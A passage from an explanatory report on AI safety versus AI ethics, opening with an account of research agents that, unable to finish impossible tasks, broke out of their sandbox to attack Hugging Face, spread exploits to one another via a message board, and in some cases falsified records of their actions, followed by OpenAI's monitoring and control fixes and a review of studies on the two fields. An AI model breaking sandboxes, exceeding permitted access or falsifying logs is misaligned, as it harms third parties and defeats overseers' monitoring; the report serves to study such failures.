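The Medicare case also makes the Hugging Face break-in harder to dismiss as a freak event. OpenAI calls that break-in "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But the Medicare agent's task, looking up statistics, had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI's report describes a similar case from 8 May, in which an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach and tried to break into the shared service to get online. In each of these cases, an agent couldn't finish its task by permitted means and kept trying.

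### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Its longer-term changes cover both the sandbox and the models. High-risk code now has to run inside isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. During training, OpenAI wants to detect and discourage misaligned behaviour more consistently, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. A new protocol will specify which teams respond when a model misbehaves and who has the authority to stop it.

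OpenAI is also expanding its use of automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff received an alert on 27 June and decided not to stop the run. The 30-minute rule seems more relevant to that mistake than better monitoring does.

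Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its dataset had falsified parts of the record of their actions, although all these cases were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who plans to rely on monitoring.

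Little outside evidence exists on whether the changes will work. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to training and assess whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR's own investigation at OpenAI did neither.

### Can a program intend an attack?

One answer is that only people have intent. OpenAI's statement about Medicare, that its models "took actions we did not intend", and Delangue's remark about malice both concern the intentions of people at OpenAI. On this view, nobody attacked Hugging Face or Medicare, and the incidents came from a faulty product and the people who built and ran it. The advantage of this view is that responsibility stays with people who can be held accountable, so a company can't blame its model as it might blame a rogue employee.

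The agents left records that would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written them. In METR's findings from August, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one explained its decision to carry on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings make it hard to believe Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

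Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), but that agent probably took part in the hacking. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

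A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour, so none of this proves that the agents had intentions as people do. The answer also depends on which intent is meant. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and there is little sign that they were trying to hurt Hugging Face, so they probably lacked intent to do harm. Their behaviour does fit an intent to subvert a system very well.

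The other answer is that defenders should treat such a system as an adversary whatever it "intends". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes roughly this position. It argues that the operator's speed and autonomy are new, whether the operator is "human or model", and recommends familiar defences such as isolating whatever runs code and limiting what each credential can do. OpenAI likewise advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown weaknesses and attack the controls meant to contain them.

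The agents' behaviour supports this answer, because they reused the faults they found, as attackers do. When one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the method on the board, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. An engineer who designs a sandbox therefore has to plan for the worst case, even if everyone agrees the program inside has no mind.

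But "adversary" doesn't fully describe the agents from the point of view of OpenAI, which made the model. Hugging Face could only lock the agents out, as it would have done with human criminals, but OpenAI could also remove the impossible tasks and stop rewarding its models for breaking the rules.

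## What do AI ethics and AI safety disagree about?

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in partly to what it had rewarded its models for in training. This is a typical AI safety explanation. A researcher in AI ethics might start with the company instead and ask why it could run such a test when outsiders carried part of the risk. The two approaches are compatible, but researchers in the two fields often treat them as rivals. They disagree about which harms should come first, what counts as evidence, what causes harm, and whose values an AI system should follow.

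### Which harms come first?

AI ethics has mostly studied harms that people already suffer, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate harms from more capable systems. The best-known criticism of the safety approach is the distraction argument. As *Mind the Gap!* puts it, a focus on unlikely but enormous risks takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI harms now, many of them in marginalised communities, and delays justice for them until a speculative danger has been dealt with.

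The argument for putting present harms first has two premises. The first is that extinction is too remote or uncertain to take priority. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply. The second is that work on extinction competes with work on present harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) says present harms should come first partly because researchers have limited resources.

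People who put extinction first usually answer the first premise with a calculation. If AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the far future, also count the generations who would never be born. If a thousand times as many people could still live, the expected loss is about eight million lives. But this result depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can check, the chance of extinction and the number of future people. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that she found this reasoning ridiculous when she first heard it.

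Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, published a much broader criticism in 2024. They object to the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do practically any task. Engineers can test a system built for a specific task because the task determines what counts as a failure. But AGI is an undefined system that "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to their paper's abstract.

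Gebru and Torres use a history of ideas to explain why so many companies want to build AGI. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the group back to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to transcend human limits. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their further claim that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements and so drawn research towards AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that companies can then call themselves AI safety organisations while they release unsafe products. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

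The history is the weakest part of Gebru and Torres's argument as a case against AI safety. An idea can have ugly origins and still be right, and they accept that not everybody who works on AGI shares these worldviews. Their point about testing doesn't depend on the history, and plenty of safety researchers could accept that point. The charge about accountability doesn't depend on the history either, because it concerns how companies use the word "safety".

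The distraction argument claims in part that people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms, and this part is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

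The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

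One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that experiment, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

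So there is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out concern about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

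The participants rated each risk on a separate scale, so they could worry more about every risk at once. Research funding is different, because a foundation that gives a million dollars to one project can't give the same million to another. Gebru's complaint in the Truthdig conversation is largely about money. She says people with these beliefs came to dominate funding in her field, and she feels they are "preventing me from doing my job". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but says longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources".

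Surveys of the public can't refute the claim that extinction research displaces work such as auditing software for bias. But a large budget for extinction research doesn't prove it either, because the donors might otherwise have spent the money on something else, such as preventing pandemics. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow grants and jobs over time and estimate where they would have gone without extinction research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* leaves the influence of funding as an open question.

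Campaigners who fear extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that talk of extinction hasn't kept the public mobilised.

### What counts as evidence?

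Safety researchers argue from theory and small examples because nobody can document human extinction as they can a past harm, with a victim, a system and a date. In the usual argument, as set out by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, AI systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision as they become more capable. Resources help with almost any such goal, so a system whose goal differs from ours may try to gather them at our expense. Experiments in which a program exploits a badly chosen reward show that developers can give a system the wrong goal, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is.

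People often fill that gap with expert opinion. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher thought that, if AI reaches human-level intelligence, there is a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who believes the figure can argue for reducing the risk without counting future generations. But the figure is a guess, and there are no past human extinctions to compare it with.

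Documented cases also have a weakness, because they exist only after someone has been harmed. A society that waits for victims before it acts can learn from a biased triage program and correct it, but it can't learn much from a disaster that happens only once.

Raji and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complain that this debate skips the more basic question of whether the product works. They cite research which found that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models with hand-written rules. They also cite a study which found that policymakers often defined AI by how human-like it was, which may lead them to neglect more ordinary problems. *Bridging the Gap* draws on their work to argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume an ability that deployed systems often lack.

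As a general answer to fears about control, that claim is out of date in 2026, because OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into Hugging Face. Those fears now apply to existing systems. Still, the consumer health tool described earlier underrated about half of the emergencies it was tested on, so a hospital buying triage software should ask Raji's question first.

The break-in also suggests that agents can perform poorly and still be dangerous. It began with agents that couldn't solve their tasks but were good enough at hacking to do damage. Hugging Face locked them out within days, so the break-in doesn't confirm the extinction scenario, but it does remove one reason for dismissing loss of control.

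The two fields agree more about tests than about forecasts. *Bridging the Gap* examined 163 AI ethics and AI safety papers that engage with the other field's concerns. About three-quarters of the papers from each field took up the theme "Safety claims must earn evidential authority". One ethics paper in the sample observes that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure, and a safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect truthfulness inside a model may instead be detecting the word "not". A language model assigned the themes and nobody checked its work independently, so the exact shares are uncertain.

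### What causes the harm?

When an AI system fails, safety researchers tend to attribute the failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to attribute it to unequal institutions, whose inequality the system then repeats on a larger scale. *Mind the Gap!* presents this as a basic difference between the fields.

The triage programs that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness had both a technical problem and a social one. Cost was the wrong target, and an engineer can replace it with a direct measure of illness. But the new measure may also reflect the unequal access to care that made cost misleading. If Black patients saw doctors less often, their records will list fewer diagnoses, and a program that counts diagnoses may still rank them too low. A hospital can check by changing the target and measuring the racial gap again. The use of cost can't explain any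 gap that remains, and even a perfect ranking wouldn't improve anyone's access to a doctor.

Institutions also contribute to safety failures. A reward for copying a software library helps explain why OpenAI's agents cheated, but not why staff let the run continue after an alarm. Papers from both fields in the *Bridging the Gap* sample largely agree that competition between developers undermines precautions.

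*Mind the Gap!* uses the term "scoping argument" for the complaint that AI ethics has no good answer to what an engineer should do if institutions cause the harm. An engineer can change a model's training data, objective or design. An instruction to make the model "just" or "inclusive" doesn't specify any of these changes, so the engineer either ignores it or guesses.

The complaint is true of some of the literature, but AI ethics has also produced plenty that people can build or carry out. An auditor of triage software can check whether, among patients the program ranked equally, one group turned out to be sicker. A datasheet records how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A hospital can read it before buying a system and see whether the data included few patients like its own. Gebru was the lead author of the paper that proposed datasheets.

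Recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision, is more mathematical. Suppose a system f refuses an applicant with characteristics x. The engineer looks for the easiest change δ that the applicant can really make and for which f(x + δ) is an approval. For example, a hypothetical bank takes half the applicant's income, subtracts their debts, and approves a loan if the result is at least 10, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Someone with an income of 30 and debts of 8 scores 7 and is refused. They could get the loan by paying off 3 of the debt or earning 6 more. Telling them to be ten years younger would be useless, even if the bank's formula gave younger applicants higher scores.

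*Bridging the Gap* sorted the remedies each field proposes into 79 categories for AI ethics and 70 for AI safety. The counts depend on how finely the paper divides the categories, and some of the 79, such as studies of working conditions for data labellers, aren't things an engineer builds. This suggests a second answer to the scoping argument, which is that some recommendations are vague as engineering because they are meant for people other than engineers. If patients should have a say in whether the hospital automates triage at all, the hospital's managers have to arrange that, because changing the model can't. Recourse has a similar limit, since it tells the applicant how to satisfy the bank's rule but not whether the rule is fair.

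### Whose values should a system follow?

*Mind the Gap!* says that safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, while ethics research treats it as a problem of justice and asks whose interests an AI system's objective represents. Specifying the objective perfectly would not answer that question.

The question comes up in ordinary training, where developers often show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and fit a "reward model" that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. A common formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. To match 60%, A's score has to be about 0.41 higher than B's. The small gap reflects the raters' disagreement, but a system that picks the higher score gives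 answer A every time, so the other 40 people never get the answer they prefer.

Developers can respond by collecting preferences from more varied groups, or by building models that users can steer towards different values. But somebody still has to decide which groups to ask and which values no user may select.

*Bridging the Gap* finds that the two fields overlap most directly on this problem. Some papers use safety methods such as reward models to study whose values a system should follow. Others doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. A safety researcher can reply that the choice of values makes no difference if nobody can get a system to follow them. The Hugging Face agents, which broke rules their developer had set, are a good example.

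*Mind the Gap!* concludes that a safe system must be just and that a just system must be controllable. The second claim is more convincing than the first. A hospital must be able to control its triage assistant to make it fair, but it could also use that control to favour rich patients.

### Should one word cover both?

Several writers have tried to end the dispute by widening the meaning of "AI safety". In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page piece in *Science*. *Bridging the Gap* cites it for the idea of "sociotechnical" safety, which brings social science into safety research and studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. This approach would suit the triage example well. But *Bridging the Gap* says it remains unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from other safety research.

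Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the widest definition of AI safety, which covers all research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject two narrower definitions. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, which makes bias and privacy marginal concerns. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude much of the theory about superintelligence that helped to start the field.

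Their reason is partly practical. How people define a field affects which research gets priority and which experts policymakers invite, so a narrow definition can indirectly lead to more harm. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and they want politicians to hear from both when discussing AI safety.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar position by counting papers. They worry that if people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, researchers with other motives will feel excluded, the public will misunderstand the field, and people who doubt the extinction forecasts will resist safety measures in general. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers. Of the eight kinds of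 risk they found, the most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

The review shows that published safety research covers much more than extinction, but it can't show how the whole field divides its effort. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", with no separate terms for fairness or bias, so they were likely to find a lot of work on robustness. The result is therefore better evidence that safety includes ordinary engineering than that it includes ethics.

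Andrew Ng (2025), a computer scientist and educator, would rather talk about "responsible AI" than "AI safety". In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, a letter written during the week of the February AI summit in Paris, he argues that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that harm depends on how people apply it. He prefers "responsible AI" because it puts the duty on the people who build and use applications. He also hopes the new term will speed up AI's benefits, and believes that the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park slowed European development "without making anyone safer".

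Ng's comparison works for fake pornography, where a person chooses to do harm with a general tool, but it works badly for AI agents. Ng himself says that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot, because the risk lies in how it was built. The Hugging Face agents resemble the aeroplane more than the laptop, since no user asked them to break in and OpenAI found part of the cause in their training. Ng's change of vocabulary is also tied to a policy, since he wants development to go faster. Gebru and Torres dislike talk of "safe AGI" as much as he dislikes "AI safety", but they want companies to build narrower systems.

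Using a single word for everything would also leave some work out, whichever word people chose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that researchers trying to prevent a harm usually assume that the outcome is harmful and measurable. Questions about either assumption often fall outside even their wide definition. For instance, engineers could equalise the average wait of two groups in the hospital's queue while patients still disagreed about whether equal waits were fair when one group was sicker. The definition would also exclude research on what AI might improve, such as new forms of political representation, because that research isn't meant to prevent harm.

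The dispute over priorities would also continue under the shared name, but outsiders would find it harder to see. A company could announce that it had doubled its spending on "AI safety" without saying whether the money went to tests for bioweapons risk or audits for bias.

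## How separate are the research communities?

Whether researchers in AI ethics and AI safety agree about priorities is a separate question from whether they work together. Three recent studies have tried to measure how separate the two fields are. One maps co-authorship, another checks whether papers in each field discuss the other, and a third asks the researchers themselves. All three find a gap, but it looks smaller in the underlying data than in the headline figures.

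### Who writes papers with whom?

For *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). Roytburg and Miller kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

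They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, and drew a tie between any two who had written a paper together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join people in the same group. Suppose a network has ten ties: four join two safety researchers, four join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten ties stay within a group, so homophily is 80%.

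In the real network, 83.1% of ties were within a group. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about half would have been, because the two groups have similar numbers of ties.

The figures for each group are lower than the overall figure. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% lead to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. Roytburg and Miller don't explain the difference, but it arises because a tie between the groups counts once in the overall figure and counts against both groups when each is measured separately. In the ten-tie example, the safety researchers have six ties, four among themselves and two to the other group, so their own figure is four out of six, or 67%, and the same is true of the ethics researchers. Combining 73.5% and 68.2% by the same arithmetic gives the overall figure of 83.1%.

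That match is a problem because the arithmetic works only if every author belongs to one of two groups, and Roytburg and Miller sorted authors into three. They counted an author as purely safety or purely ethics if all of that author's papers matched keywords from only that field's list. In the network, 27% of authors were purely safety, 22% purely ethics and 51% mixed.

The study must have put the mixed authors on one side or the other, but it doesn't say how. If it had left them out, there could be no ties between the fields, because a paper joining a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. How the mixed authors were assigned affects what the 83.1% means. The study describes it as the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field, but going by keywords, about half of the people in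 the network had worked on both.

The method also builds in some homophily, because a safety paper moves each of its co-authors towards the safety label. Roytburg and Miller tested whether their result could be due to chance by shuffling the labels among authors at random. Shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison exaggerates how divided the real network is.

When they linked papers that shared an author, instead of linking people, homophily fell to 71.2%. For safety papers alone it was 46.5%, so more than half of their ties led to ethics papers. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a "deeply insular" structure.

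The keywords may put some people in the wrong group. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so someone who studies how a bank should explain a refused loan could count as a safety researcher. The ethics list includes "hate speech" and "copyright", and a third of the 6,442 papers came from language-processing conferences, where a researcher might build a hate-speech filter without feeling part of either community. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. They used the language model to remove such mistakes, and it agreed with each of two human checkers on more than 90% of 120 decisions. But the model only filtered out papers, and the keywords still determined the label of each remaining paper and therefore of each author.

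Homophily measures only direct collaboration. Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between researchers through chains of co-authors. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The two groups are therefore somewhat further apart than expected by chance.

The figures within each group make this less striking. Five steps or fewer connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Within that distance, an ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to reach a random safety researcher than another random ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

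The paper's boldest claim is that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, but very little of this dependence is specific to the divide between safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Prolific authors with many collaborators would link two randomly chosen groups of the same researchers almost as often.

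Roytburg and Miller's table gives little support for their claim that the links collapse much faster than in the comparison networks when the best-connected authors are removed. After 200 authors were removed, the share of paths carried by the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels, it fell slightly more, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

The network shows that people in the two fields write papers together less often than expected by chance, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It can't show whether they read each other's work, and it leaves out journals, preprints and forums.

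### Do papers engage with the other field?

*Bridging the Gap* examines what papers say rather than who wrote them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, 1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety. The ethics papers are everything FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers come from the pair's earlier review of the field and from the websites of 35 organisations and individual researchers.

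A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then scored each paper on two scales from 1 to 4. With four levels, an uncertain rater can't default to a middle score. The first scale measures engagement, meaning how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions. A paper gets 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major thread, and 4 if they are the main topic. The second measures integration, meaning how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields. A paper that works entirely within one field gets 1, and a paper that builds a joint method or definition for both gets 4.

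Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so the two scales give four modes of engagement. The model could score only 3,536 of the papers because the other 19 had no full text online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
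| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

A paper in the coexistence mode presents the concerns of AI safety and AI ethics side by side without discussing how they conflict. One example starts from the premise that developers alone shouldn't decide how a language model behaves, and uses public deliberation to align the model. It draws on ideas from both fields but says little about safety researchers' concerns. A paper in the confrontation mode discusses the other field's position in order to reject it. For example, one ethics paper calls fears about losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns". Bridging papers also discuss the disagreement, but look for a problem that both fields could work on.

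Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they measured it by a low score on both scales, which doesn't show refusal. Someone who writes about training a robot on noisy data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics.

The model also had to follow strict scoring rules. Using a topic from the other field didn't count as engagement, so a FAccT paper about aligning language models would get the lowest engagement score unless it discussed AI safety as a field.

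"Disengaged" therefore mostly means "about something else". *Bridging the Gap* doesn't score papers from other pairs of neighbouring fields, which would be needed to show that the label means more than that. If 95% of computer vision papers also ignored the positions of robotics researchers, the figure for ethics and safety would be unremarkable.

The same study also suggests that the subjects of the two fields overlap more than their arguments do. One of the researchers labelled every paper with the risks and remedies it dealt with, using a combined list from both fields, though nobody checked the labels independently. Even among the disengaged papers, 17% of the labels on ethics papers came from the safety side of the list, and 28% of the labels on safety papers came from the ethics side. The two sets of papers have also become more alike in wording over the years, mainly because safety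 papers have moved towards ethics papers. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that this may partly reflect the use of AI writing tools, which make everybody's prose more similar.

The two fields differ in the 163 papers that weren't disengaged. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (26 papers against 6). Safety papers were more likely to bridge (38 against 21) and about twice as likely to coexist. Safety papers also mentioned the other field more often (40% against 25%), though mostly in passing.

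This doesn't show that ethics researchers are more hostile, because the study sampled the two fields differently. The ethics papers are the complete output of two conferences, including essays and critiques, while the safety papers come from a search for research on particular topics and from the lists of organisations. The study also leaves out forums such as LessWrong, so it wouldn't have counted a dismissive post about AI ethics there.

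Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves, 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

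The improvement may be real, since a model that has processed a whole paper can point out a passage that a person missed. But the second pair of figures isn't an independent check, because the human raters had seen the model's answers and its arguments for them. The first pair better indicates how often two separate readers would agree.

The sample of 100 disengaged papers is also too small to settle how many bridging papers there are. If the model had wrongly labelled 1% of the disengaged papers, a random sample of 100 would contain no mistakes about 37% of the time. Yet there would be about 34 mistakes across all the papers, which is a lot compared with the total of 59 bridging papers. The broad result would still hold, since even 200 mistakes would leave about nine in ten papers disengaged, but the comparisons between the rare modes are less reliable.

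### What do researchers say?

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mainly attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They classed 32 of the survey respondents as technical researchers, 26 as sociotechnical researchers (from fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction), 25 as governance researchers and 10 as doing philosophy or other conceptual work.

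The survey was mostly about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. It described four risks: programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, respondents rated how useful various methods would be for understanding and addressing it, including some that didn't involve people, such as automated tests.

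Sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also preferred these methods, but only by about 0.42 points, and the 0.32-point difference between the groups was statistically significant. Both groups' preference was weaker when the risk was low or lay in the future.

Technical researchers also reported working with people from other areas less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. The group of ten was too small to test. But 77 of the 93 participants said they worked in more than one area.

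The interviews suggest that much of the separation comes from limited money and time and from supervisors' priorities. One researcher said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI but gave it up after losing a grant. Survey participants rated lack of time as the main thing that had kept them from doing research with people, followed by lack of funding. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks planned to include the human side of the work while keeping the thesis looking technical.

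Prestige also matters. One woman in a theoretical research group avoided studies with human participants because she thought her colleagues would see them as "'woman' research". This is only one person's account, but it describes a barrier that would not appear in a map of co-authors.

These results bear only indirectly on the divide between safety and ethics, because some technical researchers work on ethics, for example by proving theorems about fair algorithms. The sample is also unusual. Only seven of the 93 participants worked in industry, and IASEAI exists to bring safety and ethics together, so its conference attendees are probably more open to the other side than most. Bo and colleagues think the real difference in attitudes to human studies is larger than they found, because sceptics were less likely to take part. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it.

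One interviewee felt that safety dominated even at a conference meant for everyone, because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought that the two communities had the same goals and that the difficulty was finding the right people to work with.

### Where does security stand?

None of the three studies counts security as a community, so none measures how close security researchers are to the safety or ethics community. Roytburg and Miller included "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" in their list of safety keywords, but told their language model that protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats is not AI safety. Their study therefore counts people who trick chatbots into breaking their rules as safety researchers and leaves out people who protect the servers that chatbots run on. Only 112 of the 6,442 papers came from SaTML, and the twelve conferences include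 none of the big computer-security ones, such as USENIX Security.

*Bridging the Gap* likewise counts jailbreaks, poisoned data and other attacks among the risks that safety research deals with. The survey by Bo and colleagues doesn't list security as a research area, so a security researcher who filled it in would probably have ticked "technical".

*AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) had already sorted research this way. It counted papers published between 1985 and 2019 and classed AI ethics and AI policy as branches of AI safety, alongside a technical branch that included both fairness and resistance to attacks. Because it treated ethics as part of safety, it couldn't have found a divide between the two. In their earlier review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the vocabulary of AI safety papers and found four clusters, one of which covered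 attacks and defences. They took this as a sign that AI safety continues older kinds of safety work, and compared the research on attacks to the protection of digital infrastructure.

*Bridging the Gap* contains one indirect clue about security. None of its 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers works on what the study calls "robustness and adversarial resilience". About 20% of the disengaged papers do, and at that rate around 12 of the 59 bridging papers would too. The two fields meet mostly over values and governance, and rarely over how to build a system that withstands an attack.

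The clue is weaker than it looks, because the category is much wider than security. It includes methods for coping with unfamiliar inputs and for learning from less data, neither of which requires an attacker. And nine of the bridging papers, about 15%, do discuss the malicious exploitation of AI systems, though they treat attacks as a risk and don't develop defences.

A limited search found no study that measures AI security as a third community alongside the other two. The closest is *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which examines the papers cited in 37 overviews of AI security and argues that researchers may have too little incentive to work on defences compared with attacks. It covers only security, and acknowledges that its sources may not fully capture safety, alignment or governance. It therefore can't show whether people who study attacks also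 work with people who study alignment or bias.

Others have asserted, without measuring it, that security is separate. *Building Trust* (2024) says that AI security and AI safety need different skills and collaborators. Security requires cryptography, network security, access management and knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The paper says the skills for safety have historically been missing from the security community and are more common in the trust and privacy teams of social media companies. That may well be true of many teams, but one could check it against co-authorship records.

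A proper study would have to include the security conferences and sort people by something other than keywords, such as where they publish or what they call themselves. The result would depend heavily on how the study divided the groups. In the earlier network of ten ties, two of the four ties between safety researchers might connect an alignment researcher with a jailbreak researcher. If so, counting jailbreak researchers as a separate security group would lower homophily from 80% to 60%, although the collaborations are the same. Adding papers from the security conferences could raise it again if the people who publish there mostly write with one another.

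## Which methods do the three share, and where do their aims conflict?

People in AI security, AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together, but all three groups test systems by trying to make them fail, report the flaws they find, and write documents to justify putting a system into use. They look for different things, however, so a result that satisfies one team may be of little use to another.

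### Red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

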